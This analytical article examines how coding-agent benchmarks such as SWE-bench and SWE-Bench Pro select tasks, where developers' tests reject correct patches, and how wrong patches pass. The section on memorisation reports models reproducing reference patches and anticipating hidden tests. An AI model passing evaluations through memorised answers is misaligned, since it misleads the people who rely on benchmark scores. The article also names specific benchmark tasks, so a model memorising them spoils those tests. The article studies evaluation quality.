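Django's large share of SWE-bench's tasks has several causes, so it is weak evidence about testing habits. The proportion of changed code that a project's older tests already run is more direct evidence. For SWE-bench's projects, Mündler and colleagues found that older tests ran 70% of the lines that a repair later changed. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* made a similar measurement on merged agent-written pull requests and found 61.5% in Java but only 27.0% in Python. New features lower that figure, because older tests are unlikely to run code that didn't exist when they were written. The closest match to SWE-bench's tasks is a group of 141 Python bug fixes that came with tests, where older tests ran 36.4% of the changed lines. The two studies counted lines differently, but a gap this large suggests that SWE-bench's projects, which are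 all in Python, are unusually well tested.

Builders of later benchmarks often select projects for both popularity and testing. *SWE-Compass* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 2,000 tasks of eight kinds, accepted only projects with at least 500 stars, more than 1,000 issues and pull requests, and unit tests that run. But popularity doesn't reliably indicate good testing. The median project in the Java sample of Milanese and colleagues had three stars, yet in a typical project there, people changed tests in about 46% of their pull requests. A minimum number of stars therefore excludes small, well-tested projects along with untested ones.

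### Work that unit tests rarely check

Haque and colleagues measured how often agent-written pull requests of each type touched a test file. A language model assigned the types, so some labels are wrong. The table gives the percentage for each type, leaving out pull requests whose main purpose was testing.

| Type of change | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot | Cursor | Devin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
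| Feature | 58 | 55 | 48 | 30 | 33 |
| Bug fix | 45 | 36 | 46 | 27 | 40 |
| Documentation | 13 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Other | 34 | 27 | 29 | 21 | 27 |

Documentation made up between 7% and 13% of each agent's pull requests. Going by these figures, it made up about 2% or less of each agent's pull requests that touched tests. Selecting only pull requests that touch tests therefore reduces the share of documentation changes, at least for agents.

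Four of the five agents tested features more often than fixes. If human developers do the same, the test requirement alone should slightly favour features, and something else must explain why so many benchmarks consist mainly of bug fixes.

The best evidence on the types that the table groups under "Other" comes from a finished benchmark. In *SWE-Bench++*, Wang, Ramalho and colleagues (2025) built 11,133 tasks in 11 programming languages from pull requests that edited test files, and labelled 488 of them by hand. The sample contained 298 bug fixes and 150 features, but only 22 refactorings, 12 performance improvements, one dependency update and one change to build settings. Such work is therefore rare among the finished tasks, but the counts don't measure how common it was among the changes that the filters removed.

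Refactoring is scarce because of the scoring rule. Suppose the developer of the shop library splits `parse_price` into two tidier functions that return the same prices. Every test that passed before still passes, so there is no fail-to-pass test and no task. The 22 refactorings in the sample probably moved or renamed something that the tests use, which would make the new tests fail on the old code. Researchers have had to build separate benchmarks for refactoring. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes one, SWE-Bench ProMax, which has 170 refactoring tasks that experts selected from real commits in seven languages. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* lists another, SWE-Refactor, with 1,099 tasks from 18 Java projects.

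Configuration tasks were so scarce that Xu, Deng and colleagues made their own. They randomly removed or replaced packages in working Dockerfiles, which contain the instructions for building packaged environments. They kept the versions that failed consistently and asked agents to repair them. These tasks have a clear pass or fail, but the faults are artificial, and repairing them is quite different from moving a project to a new database or release system.

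Performance fixes are harder to classify. An ordinary unit test checks a result and does not measure how long it took, which is why benchmarks of code speed time the program instead. But the Django ticket about missing login details was partly about wasted work, and it became a SWE-bench task because the test could count database queries and password hashes. A performance fix can meet the test requirement when its developer finds something to count in place of measuring time. Badertdinov and colleagues leave direct measures of speed and memory use to future work.

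Layout changes seem to be missing, but this is an inference because none of these counts has a category for them. A unit test can check that a chart has two axes, but it can't easily check that the labels are readable. Some visual problems are still included. In SWE-bench, 32% of the Matplotlib tasks have an image in the issue, compared with 2% of all tasks. Wang and colleagues say their method doesn't yet support user interface work, and they suggest checks that can interpret images.

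### How many SWE-bench tasks are bug fixes?

Jimenez and colleagues counted the labels that projects attached to the issues used for SWE-bench tasks. Of 2,289 labels, 442 marked bugs, 39 marked regressions (features that used to work and then broke) and 167 marked feature requests. The other 1,641, or 72%, fit none of these groups. Many describe a part of the program, such as "printing", or are meant to attract volunteers, such as "good first issue". At least one, "Wrong Result", seems to describe a bug.

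The team says that most of the issues concern bug fixes, but its counts can't confirm this because they are counts of labels, and one issue can have several labels or none. Of the classified labels, 74% mark bugs or regressions and 26% mark features. Using these percentages to estimate the shares of issues assumes that projects label both kinds of issue equally often.

Other researchers report higher shares of bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified. Xu, Deng and colleagues list it as bug fixing only. *One to More, More to One* (2026) used a model to label the tasks and found that 87.0% were bug fixes and 86.2% changed a single file. The same model classified only 47.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro as bug fixes, and 59.2% of them required changes across several modules.

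Although SWE-bench Pro also relies on existing tests, it includes many tasks that add features. One likely reason is that its task descriptions include the names of the functions that the tests use, so the builders can keep a feature even when its tests call new functions.

### Features that introduce new names

SWE-bench's import-error filter removes tasks whose tests fail on the old code because a name is missing. The filter should remove features more often than fixes, since a new feature usually brings new functions or classes. This is an inference, because Jimenez and colleagues don't say how many features the filter removed.

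Wang and colleagues designed SWE-Bench++ to keep such tasks. Their program runs the tests on three versions of a project. The "base" version is the project just before the pull request, "before" adds only the changes to test files, and "after" contains the whole pull request.

Suppose the shop library were written in Java, where a program must compile before any of it can run. A developer adds a `convert_currency` function and a test that calls it. The base version compiles, but the "before" version doesn't, because its test calls a function that doesn't exist yet. The "after" version compiles and passes the test. An ordinary two-run check would discard this pull request as a broken build. SWE-Bench++ takes the missing name as evidence that the feature was absent, and counts the newly added tests that pass in the "after" version as fail-to-pass tests. If the "before" version compiles, the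 usual rule applies.

The method is less exact than running each test on the old code. If the developer had also added a test that "80" gives 80, the failed build would have stopped that test from running too. The test would then enter the fail-to-pass list even though the old code already handled "80" correctly. A failed build also doesn't always mean that the commit adds a feature, because a developer who fixed the comma bug by adding and testing a `strip_separators` function would cause the same failure.

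Keeping these tasks brings back the problem that the import-error filter was meant to solve, because an agent can't know that the tests expect the name `convert_currency`. When a description leaves out something the tests need, SWE-Bench++ takes the function's name and arguments from the reference patch and adds them as a hint. It correctly decided whether a hint was necessary for 94.6% of 243 tasks that senior reviewers had labelled. The hints make the tasks fairer, but they also provide part of the design that a developer building the feature would have had to work out.

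The process started with 137,048 pull requests that had linked issues and edited test files. Of these, 28,513 ran and produced readable test results. Checks for unstable tests and unclear descriptions reduced them to 11,133, or 8.1% of the original set. The share that ran was about 40% in Python, Go and JavaScript but about 10% in C, C++ and C#, so the process also favours languages whose projects are easy to build.

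Feature requests made up 38.5% of the issues in the hand-labelled sample, which would mean about 4,300 in the whole benchmark. Wang and colleagues compare this with about 9% in SWE-bench. That 9% is probably too low if it comes from issue labels like those that Jimenez and colleagues counted, because most of those labels don't identify the type of issue. The difference may also partly reflect SWE-Bench++'s different projects and ten additional languages. Wang and colleagues measured how much the yield fell without their environment templates and without their custom log readers, but they report no such result for the three-version rule. The rule very likely recovers some features, but we don't know how many. It recovers none that came without tests, because every candidate had to edit test files.

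### Small changes and intermediate steps

Small changes often come without tests. Milanese and colleagues used a statistical model of their Java projects to estimate how often pull requests of different sizes include test changes. In a typical project, the share was 20.9% for changes of 10 lines, 43.8% for 50 lines and 85.3% for 1,000 lines. Part of this increase is circular, because the line counts include test code. Still, the difference is so large that a benchmark that requires tests must contain too few small changes, and changes like the one-line fix to `parse_price` are the most likely to be missing.

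Individual commits may also lack the complete tests that a benchmark needs. For *TeleSWEBench*, Gajjar, Mamaghani and colleagues (2026) collected more than 15,000 commits from srsRAN, an open-source C++ program that runs 5G mobile networks. They found that only merge commits, which join a finished line of work to the main project, consistently included complete tests and all the files needed to compile them.

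This fits the way developers usually work. A developer might change the definition of a message in one commit, update the code that sends it in the next, and add the test and its data in a third. The program may not compile after the first commit, and the second still has no test for the change. Only the merge is sure to contain all the parts. SWE-bench largely avoids the problem by treating the whole pull request as one change.

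TeleSWEBench therefore relies mainly on merge commits. Gajjar and colleagues matched program files to test files with similar names and paths, then had language models write a task description for each suitable commit. This produced descriptions for 313 commits, about 2% of the history. Versions of some tasks with more detailed instructions bring the total to 734. Missing tests don't explain all of the loss, because the models couldn't write an acceptable description for some commits.

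The 313 commits behind these tasks change 18.4 files on average, compared with 5.6 for all commits in the history, but their median is only 5 because a few very large merges raise the average. A score on these tasks measures how well an agent can reproduce finished work. It is much weaker evidence of whether the agent could take over halfway through, when the code doesn't yet compile and the developer hasn't written any tests.

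### Is the gap closing as agents write more code?

The rise in testing that Haque and colleagues found varied by agent. By July 2025, Codex touched tests in 58% of its pull requests, Claude Code in 55%, Copilot in 44% and Cursor in 23%. These figures predate current agents by more than a year.

In the newer data of Milanese and colleagues, when pull requests of equal size are compared within a typical project, 55.0% of those involving an agent changed tests, compared with 45.8% of those with no sign of one. Pooling all the projects hides this difference because agents did more of their work in projects with less testing.

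When Milanese and colleagues divided the projects into thirds by how often people changed tests, the median advantage of agents over people was 5.6 percentage points in the third that tested least, 13.8 in the middle third and 2.7 in the third that tested most. In 114 of the 391 projects, agents tested less often than people. Projects that rarely test will probably remain under-represented in these benchmarks even if agents write most of their code.

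A changed test file doesn't guarantee a usable task, either. A test can distinguish the old code from the new only if it runs something that the pull request changed. Among Java pull requests that changed both code and tests, Milanese and colleagues could link a changed test to the changed code in 57.5% of those with an agent and 55.1% of those without, for a typical project. These are minimum figures, because they analyzed the code without running it and missed some links.

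*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* compares test runs with and without the agent's tests for 605 merged Python pull requests that changed both code and tests. In only 22.5% of them, the agent's tests ran changed lines that the older tests had missed. In most of the others, the agent added tests that ran different code. An agent's test can still be useful if it checks the result of a line that older tests only run. But if no test runs the changed lines, the pull request is unlikely to yield a fail-to-pass test.

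As agents write more code, benchmark builders should therefore have more tested features and fixes to use, though fewer than the rising share of test files suggests. They will gain few tested documentation changes, since each agent touched tests in at most 13% of its documentation pull requests.

### Are the missing changes easier or harder for agents?

Changes without tests tend to be smaller, which suggests that they are easier. Among the closed pull requests that Haque and colleagues studied, the median Codex pull request changed 39 lines without tests and 133 with them. Excluding the test code would reduce the second figure to roughly 80. The other agents show the same pattern. If smaller changes are easier, agents score lower on a benchmark that only includes changes with tests than they would on a representative sample of everyday work.

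An agent working on a SWE-bench task can run dozens of older tests to see whether it has broken something. But in 65% of the merged Python pull requests in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, the older tests ran none of the changed lines. The existing tests won't catch an agent's mistakes in such a change, so the agent has to write a useful test itself to find them that way.

Maintainers did not consistently merge a larger share of pull requests with tests than of those without. For four of the five agents, the two merge rates differed by four percentage points or less, while Devin's were 44.1% with tests and 60.6% without. Haque and colleagues also looked only at pull requests linked to an issue, which are closer to SWE-bench tasks. In that group, maintainers merged a larger share of the pull requests without tests from Codex, Copilot and Devin, but a larger share of those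 with tests from Claude Code and Cursor.

Merging is also a weak measure of difficulty. A maintainer may accept a wrong change because no test reveals the error. The agents usually decided for themselves when to write tests, and they may have skipped them for changes that looked trivial. Xu, Deng and colleagues report clear differences in difficulty between their eight types of task, but a tested and an untested bug fix have the same type, so these results don't show whether tested and untested changes differ in difficulty.

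A better test would give agents both kinds of change and grade them the same way. CropChat, the benchmark that Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) present in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, would be suitable for this. It has 242 tasks from recorded sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, and 57.9% of the reference patches change no test file. Lu and colleagues generated new tests for every task, so a comparison of scores on the two groups wouldn't depend on which developers had written tests. The best agent solved 39.3% of all the tasks on a single attempt, but that figure combines the two groups. Separate scores would still leave out the smallest changes, because Lu and colleagues required at least 100 changed lines outside the tests. They also excluded changes that only affect documentation.

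## How well do developers' tests judge solutions they were not written for?

Developers' tests often fail correct solutions that someone else wrote, and they often pass incorrect ones. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, mostly in ways that can make correct solutions fail. In SWE-bench Verified, most estimates put the share of passing solutions that are wrong between 8% and 22%.

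A developer usually writes a test for one fix. The test may use that fix's function names or cover other repairs in the same pull request, and it may miss inputs the developer never considered. This does little harm inside the project, where the test only has to check one version of the code, but a benchmark runs the same test on many solutions the developer never saw.

### Tests that depend on the developer's choices

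Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, includes a program called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a project's classes. In the issue behind the task `pylint-4551`, a user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developer's fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the new tests import by name, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. An agent can make pyreverse read type hints without a function of that name, but Python then stops with an `ImportError` before it runs any test in the file.

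SWE-bench's import-error filter should have removed this task, because the old code has no `get_annotation` either. OpenAI, which published the example in its February 2026 audit, does not explain how the task passed the filter.

In `sympy-18199`, the tests cover more work than the description asks for. The task concerns `nthroot_mod`, a SymPy function that looks for whole numbers $x$ satisfying

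$$x^n \equiv a \pmod p$$

which means that $x^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $p$. A user tried $a = 17^2$, $n = 5$ and $p = 17$. Since $17^2$ divides evenly by 17, $x = 0$ is a solution, but the function did not return it. An agent can fix this by adding a check for a remainder of zero.

The developer's pull request also resolved two other issues and made the function work when $p$ is not a prime number. Its tests cover all three issues, but the task description includes only the one about the missing zero. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the issue they were given but failed the tests for the other two. The tests were reasonable for the pull request, and an agent given all three issues could have aimed to pass them.

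OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives a third example. A user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn noticed that a setting called `copy` had no effect and asked whether they had missed something. The maintainers decided to phase the setting out, and their test requires a warning about its removal in the exact wording they settled on in a discussion that the agent never sees. An agent that made `copy` work would fail the test, even though this would be a sensible response to the user's question.

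OpenAI at first called tests like pylint's "narrow" and tests like SymPy's "wide". It now calls the first group "overly strict tests" and the second "underspecified prompts". The new name for the second group is fairer to developers, because the problem is often how the benchmark paired a description with the tests.

### How many tasks are unfair?

In 2024, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team had 93 Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on two problems: a vague description, and fail-to-pass tests that would reject valid solutions. The team removed a task if any reviewer rated either problem 2 or higher. Reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for unfair tests and 38.3% for vague descriptions. The team removed 68.3% of the tasks for these and other faults, which left about 540. It selected 500 of those for SWE-bench Verified, keeping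 as many tasks as possible that would take a developer more than an hour.

OpenAI says this filter probably removed too many tasks. If the three reviewers had each independently flagged 27% of the tasks for unfair tests, together they would have flagged 61.1%. They were looking at the same tests and presumably often agreed, so the typical reviewer probably flagged between 27% and 61.1%.

The filter more than doubled the best score of OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 16% on SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The remaining tasks were easier on average, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests that the reviewers had removed many nearly impossible tasks at every level of difficulty.

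The annotators who screened SWE-bench Verified missed some flawed tasks, including `pylint-4551` and `sympy-18199`. In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI examined 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Calculated from OpenAI's percentages, 49 tasks had overly strict tests, 26 had tests for behaviour that the description left out, and 7 had other problems.

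The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks, which were chosen because a model often failed them. A model is more likely to fail a task with unfair tests, so this selection turns up more flaws than a random sample would. At least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks (82) are flawed. The share could be higher because the audit did not include the other 362 tasks, and o3 may have passed some with unfair tests by happening to make the same choices as the developer.

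### Telling the agent what the tests require

After the February audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has 1,865 tasks (731 of them public) from 41 projects. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent false rejections by giving agents more information. They rewrote each problem description and added a list of requirements based on the tests and the reference patch. Where the tests call new functions, an interface section gives their names and arguments. Human reviewers also removed fail-to-pass tests that were irrelevant to the description or too broad.

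In one task, the agent must add Google Books as a source of book data for Open Library, an online catalogue. The requirements name a function, `stage_from_google_books`, and specify what should happen if Google returns more than one match. When a test checks for an exact error message, the requirements are supposed to include it. With requirements like these, an agent working on `pylint-4551` would have known to write `get_annotation`.

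Deng and colleagues also ran two models without the requirements and interfaces. GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to false rejections, but the requirements also describe what to build, so an agent without them may leave out part of a feature that the tests rightly check. The experiment can't separate these two causes.

The extra detail also changes the task. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their main scores measure how well a model implements a detailed request, not how well it resolves an ambiguous one. A developer who receives an ordinary issue has to resolve the ambiguity and implement the change.

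Even with this information, many tasks were still unfair. For the July 2026 audit, OpenAI ran an automated filter over the descriptions, tests and past attempts for all 731 public tasks, and it flagged 286. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways:

- Agents built on Codex explored each project and ran its tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set.
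- Five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed their own opinion before they consulted the automated analysis. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

The estimate of about 30% lies between these two results. It could be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

The two groups disagreed most about tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the public tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. By either count, most of the broken tasks had overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading descriptions.

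According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro, collects 119 publicly reported problem tasks and revises 102 of them. In 75 cases, the tests were too narrow because they required particular strings, types, orderings or behaviour at boundary values that the task did not specify. A list of function names would not have prevented most of these problems.

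OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that the company published its findings from both audits but not its verdict on each task. Other researchers therefore can't recalculate an agent's score using only the tasks OpenAI considered sound.

### Passing an unfair test from memory

An agent that remembers the developer's solution can pass a test that would be unfair to anyone else. Django 4.1 introduced a parameter called `edit_only`, which stops a group of web forms from creating new records. The tests for `django-14725` use this parameter, but the task description does not require that name, so an agent could provide the same feature under another name and fail. The import-error filter does not catch tests that depend on new parameters.

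GPT-5.2 passed. Its written reasoning included a reference to an `edit_only` parameter, perhaps added to Django "around 4.1 or 4.2", a remark that the code being edited might be older than that, and a prediction that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. The parameter's name almost certainly came from later Django code or release notes in the model's training data.

This was one of 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved and that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Memorization may not explain all 31 solutions, because a model can sometimes produce the right name by following a project's naming conventions. OpenAI accepts that some models might have produced a function like `get_annotation` without having seen it.

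OpenAI looked for memorised solutions more directly by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had 15 turns to try different approaches with each model. All three models reproduced the reference patch or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini, given only a task's name, reproduced a corrected rule for validating usernames and the line numbers of the change. OpenAI published examples but no rate, so the test shows that the models had seen some solutions, but not how many.

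The same questioning turned up fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model recited a complete reference patch. But the scores on that benchmark are hard to explain if no model can pass an unfair task. By the July audit, the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. The agent-assisted review found only 531 of the tasks sound, and the engineers found only 482. The top model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the first count or 105 by the second.

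Tests that check too little can explain about 30 of the 56, or 69 of the 105. In the other 26 to 36 tasks, the model passed despite an unfair test or a faulty description. It may have remembered the solution or guessed it, and some unfair tests reject only certain correct solutions. Ganhotra notes that AI companies have acknowledged the risk of memorisation. OpenAI attached a warning about it to GPT-5.5's score on SWE-Bench Pro, and Anthropic reported that its memorisation checks on Claude Opus 4.7 had flagged some tasks in both benchmarks.

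### Wrong solutions that pass

A SymPy user found that creating the point (1, 2) with automatic evaluation switched off raised an error. The message said that imaginary coordinates were not allowed, although neither number was imaginary. The check for imaginary coordinates was faulty, and the developer repaired it. CodeStory, a coding agent, instead skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy then accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates. The patch passed because none of the tests used for grading included such a point.

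Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) made an early count of these false acceptances in *SWE-Bench+*. They compared each of 251 passing patches from a GPT-4-based agent with its reference patch. They attributed 78 of the passes (31%) to weak tests, where the patches were wrong, were incomplete or changed a different part of the program. In another 82 cases, the issue or its comments already contained the solution. On SWE-bench Verified, 25 of the agent's 112 passing patches (22%) were wrong or incomplete.

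These figures describe an agent that solved only about 12% of SWE-bench, and some of the verdicts are doubtful. A patch that changes a different file from the one the developer chose can still fix the bug. One patch judged incorrect was meant to let programs read an ordered set backwards. The developer's code reversed the dictionary that stores the items, and the agent's code reversed that dictionary's keys. Aleithan and colleagues say the outputs are entirely different, but reversing a Python dictionary gives its keys in reverse order, so the two should match. People can easily make this kind of mistake when they judge patches by reading them.

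Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied 877 passing patches that three agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, running code as well as reading it. They first ran each project's full test suite instead of only the edited test files, ignoring tests of coding style and tests that failed at random. Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the reference patch passed, which lowered the agents' scores by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points. One Django patch saved session data in a form that Django's existing function for older data could not read.

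Running the full suite is unlikely to reject a correct solution, because the additional tests mostly check behaviour that the project already had and can't depend on names the developer invented for the fix. But these tests can't show whether a patch handles the new behaviour correctly.

Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, which uses a language model to write tests that pass on the agent's patch and fail on the reference patch, or the reverse. It found a difference in 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). Two patches can behave differently and both be acceptable, so they examined 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

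If the sample is typical, about 74 of the 260 patches are wrong. Another 23 failed the full suite but showed no difference in PatchDiff. That makes 97 wrong patches, or 11% of the 877. If all the undecided patches were also wrong, the figure would be about 31%.

### Adding tests to find more errors

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to add tests to SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 tasks. They identified 345 wrong patches that had passed, 176 on Lite and 169 on Verified. One was for the charting library seaborn, where a user wanted curve fitting to handle missing data. The developer's test used data with gaps in both the x and y columns. The patch, written by an IBM agent, removed the gaps from each column separately and raised an error if the columns then had different lengths. It passed the developer's test but failed when only the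 x column had a gap.

Besides adding tests, Yu and colleagues repaired the program that reads test results from SWE-bench's logs. Django sometimes prints a test's name on one line and its result on the next, and the old program had read a comment, "Regression for #9362", as the name of a test. Errors like this affected 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On those 500 tasks, the added tests exposed 92 wrong patches and the repaired program exposed 79, with a small overlap. After these corrections, the two leading agents, which had scored 55.0% and 54.2%, tied at 53.6%.

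UTBoost found weak tests in only 26 of the Verified tasks. It compares agents' passing patches with the reference patch, so it can't examine a task that no agent has passed or find an error that no agent has made.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, avoided this limit by creating the errors themselves. Their system, PROBE, makes altered copies of the reference patch, called mutants. Fixed rules produce some of them, for example by reversing a condition or stopping a loop after one round, and a language model writes others that resemble a developer's mistakes. When PROBE ran the developers' tests on every mutant, at least one mutant passed them all in 385 of the 500 Verified tasks (77%).

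The 77% figure may overstate the share of tasks with inadequate tests, because a changed patch may still do everything the issue asks, although Li and colleagues used a language model to remove changed patches that behaved the same as the original. PROBE produced new tests that met its own quality checks for 211 tasks, or 42%. When the team applied these tests to ten leading agents, the agents' scores fell by 4.2 to 9.0 points.

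One of PROBE's new tests caught an incomplete Django fix. The issue asked for a change to `escape()`, which makes text safe to display on a web page. Another function, `urlize()`, turns web addresses into links and has to undo that formatting first. The developer updated both functions, but the agent Trae updated only `escape()`. Trae's patch passed the developer's tests because they checked only the output of `escape()`. PROBE's test ran text through both functions and checked the finished link.

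Li and colleagues examined a sample of 77 tasks to see why the tests had missed the mutants. In 56%, the tests tried too few inputs. In 19%, they skipped one of the paths through the changed code, and in 17% they checked the result too loosely. In the remaining 8%, they missed problems that depend on the surrounding system, such as a password that is already stored there.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later project with the same lead author as UTBoost, found many more errors. Its system writes tests for code that the fix affects, then creates mutants that pass and writes more tests to reject them. It rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches from 30 agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

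The results for SWE-bench Verified vary widely:

| Method | Passing patches examined | Share judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the patches (*SWE-Bench+*) | 112 from one agent | 22% |
| Full test suite and PatchDiff | 877 from three agents | 11% (estimate) |
| UTBoost's added tests | 11,041 from 30 agents | 1.0% |
| PROBE | about 3,850 from ten agents | 8.5% |
| SWE-ABS | 11,041 from 30 agents | 19.8% |

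The UTBoost figure comes from SWE-ABS, which ran both sets of tests on the same patches. The gap between 1.0% and 19.8% is therefore due to the tests, not the agents.

Harder tasks don't seem to have better tests. On a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, SWE-ABS lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on Verified. The Pro sample included only tasks that at least one agent had passed, so it doesn't represent the whole benchmark. Still, the result is consistent with the OpenAI engineers' finding that many Pro tests check too little.

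### When stronger tests become unfair

Added tests can have the same fault as those in `pylint-4551`, because the language model that writes them usually sees the reference patch. When Yu and colleagues checked the SWE-ABS tests by hand, they found that 53 of the 500 tasks (10.6%) had new tests tied to details of the developer's solution. They corrected these tests before calculating the 19.8%. They call the 10.6% a false-negative rate, but it is the share of tasks with a faulty test, not the share of correct patches that the tests rejected.

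Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. One Django task asks for a change in how Django passes a database password to another program. The reference patch converts the password to text first, and 25 agent patches do not. They work when the password is already text, which is the only case the developer tested. SWE-ABS added a test with a number as the password and rejected all 25. Those rejections are fair only if Django should accept a number there, and Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't mention whether it should.

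*TestJack* (2026) reports that its audit of individual solutions confirmed only 50.4% of SWE-ABS's rejections. It argues that SWE-ABS bases its expected results on the reference patch and so can penalise choices that the task leaves open, such as the wording of an error message. This is not a neutral comparison, because TestJack is a competing system and used its own audit as the standard. If half of the rejections on SWE-bench Verified were also unfounded, the 19.8% would fall to about 10%, close to the results from PatchDiff and PROBE. But the two projects tested different sets of solutions, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

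Li and colleagues tried to prevent unfair rejections by checking their new tests. Each test had to pass on the reference patch and fail on at least one mutant. It also had to pass on rewritten versions of the reference patch, with renamed variables or rearranged loops but the same behaviour. They then used a language model to look for tests that still depended on the developer's implementation. The last two checks removed 302 of 1,316 tests. In a sample of 66 rejected patches, they considered at most one rejection questionable.

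The rewritten patches can expose a test that depends on how the code is arranged, but not one that requires a particular result when several are acceptable, because every rewritten patch gives the same result as the original. If the developer chose a particular error message, for example, all the rewritten patches produce that message too.

The 51 patches that Wang and colleagues could not classify show why this is difficult to fix. In one of them, a user of Matplotlib could not save a figure to a file because the figure contained a link to the window that displayed it. CodeStory's patch removed the link when saving and left it empty when the figure was loaded again, while the developer's patch kept it available after loading. The user asked only for saving to work, and neither the issue nor the project specifies what should happen to the link. A test that accepted only the developer's behaviour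 would fail CodeStory's patch, even though the agent did what the user had asked.

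## How can a benchmark write tests for a commit that has none?

A language model can read the developer's change and write the missing test. The benchmark builder then keeps the test if it fails on the old code and passes on the new code. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) used this method to collect 8,135 tasks, over 2.5 times as many as it could have collected from GitHub issues. However, the test only has to agree with the developer's code, so it may require something the developer did by accident.

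### Using the original function as the answer key

The method grew out of *R2E* (Jain, Shetty and colleagues, 2024), an earlier project with the same lead author. *R2E* turned ordinary functions from GitHub projects into coding tasks. The AI system receives the function's docstring (a short description inside the function) and the rest of the project, and has to recreate the function.

A test needs an input and an expected result, and the result is harder for a model to get right. R2E's tests, which Jain and colleagues call equivalence tests, get the expected result by running the original function on the same input. For the shop library, a generated test might run both the original `parse_price` and the new version on "80" and "7.5", then check that the answers match.

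Many functions need more than text as input. One task uses `indexer`, a function from the signal-processing library TorchSig that lists the recordings in a folder. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a test that creates a temporary folder, fills it with small files and runs both versions of `indexer` on it. The test then compares how many recordings each version found, and the size and position of each recording's data. A test with this kind of setup code is called a test harness.

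To validate a harness, the team ran the original function against itself. A working harness should pass this check, but only about 44% did. Of the failures, 40% came from a wrong type or value in the test, 21% from problems with files or other parts of the environment, and 25% from the comparison itself. Two copies of a complex object may not count as equal even when they hold the same data, so a good test has to compare their contents one by one.

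Predicting the results would have worked less well. For functions that depend only on code in their own file, 52% of the equivalence harnesses were valid, compared with 35% when the model had to predict each result. For functions that depend on other files, the rates were closer, at 35% and 31%.

Jain and colleagues selected 246 functions for the final benchmark from 9,825 candidates in 429 projects. The benchmark's tests cover an average of 92% of the branches in each function. The team had a model rewrite the docstrings using inputs and outputs recorded during the tests, then removed functions with special cases that a short description couldn't cover. They acknowledge that running a branch is a weaker check than catching an error in it, and leave mutation testing to later work.

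R2E needs no developer tests, but its tasks come from functions, not commits. Each function has only one version, which is correct by definition. A commit has an old version of the code and a new one, and a useful test has to give different results on the two.

### The SWEGEN recipe

SWEGEN, the collection method in R2E-Gym, starts from individual commits in Python projects with long histories and doesn't require a pull request or an issue. Jain, Singh and colleagues kept a commit only if it changed no more than five files and 100 lines outside the tests, with a patch of at most 2,000 characters. The commit could add up to three functions or similar units of code, edit up to three and delete at most one. A language model then judged which of the remaining commits were suitable.

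These limits favour small fixes, which the test requirement tends to exclude. But the filters also prioritised commits with matching code and test changes and ranked documentation last, so the collection isn't a representative sample of untested work.

The team then built the project as it was before and after the commit. Old code often fails with current libraries, so they wrote scripts that try several combinations of versions. The script for pandas, a data analysis library, tries Python 3.7, then 3.8, then 3.10, each with different versions of other packages, and stops at the first combination that works. Jain and colleagues call this step semi-manual and hard to scale.

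If the commit came with tests, SWEGEN runs them on both versions and keeps any that are fail-to-pass, as SWE-bench does. If it didn't, a language model writes new ones. SWEGEN adapts this step from Agentless, a repair system that writes tests to help choose among its own candidate patches. SWEGEN also gives the model the reference patch, which Agentless doesn't have when it writes its tests.

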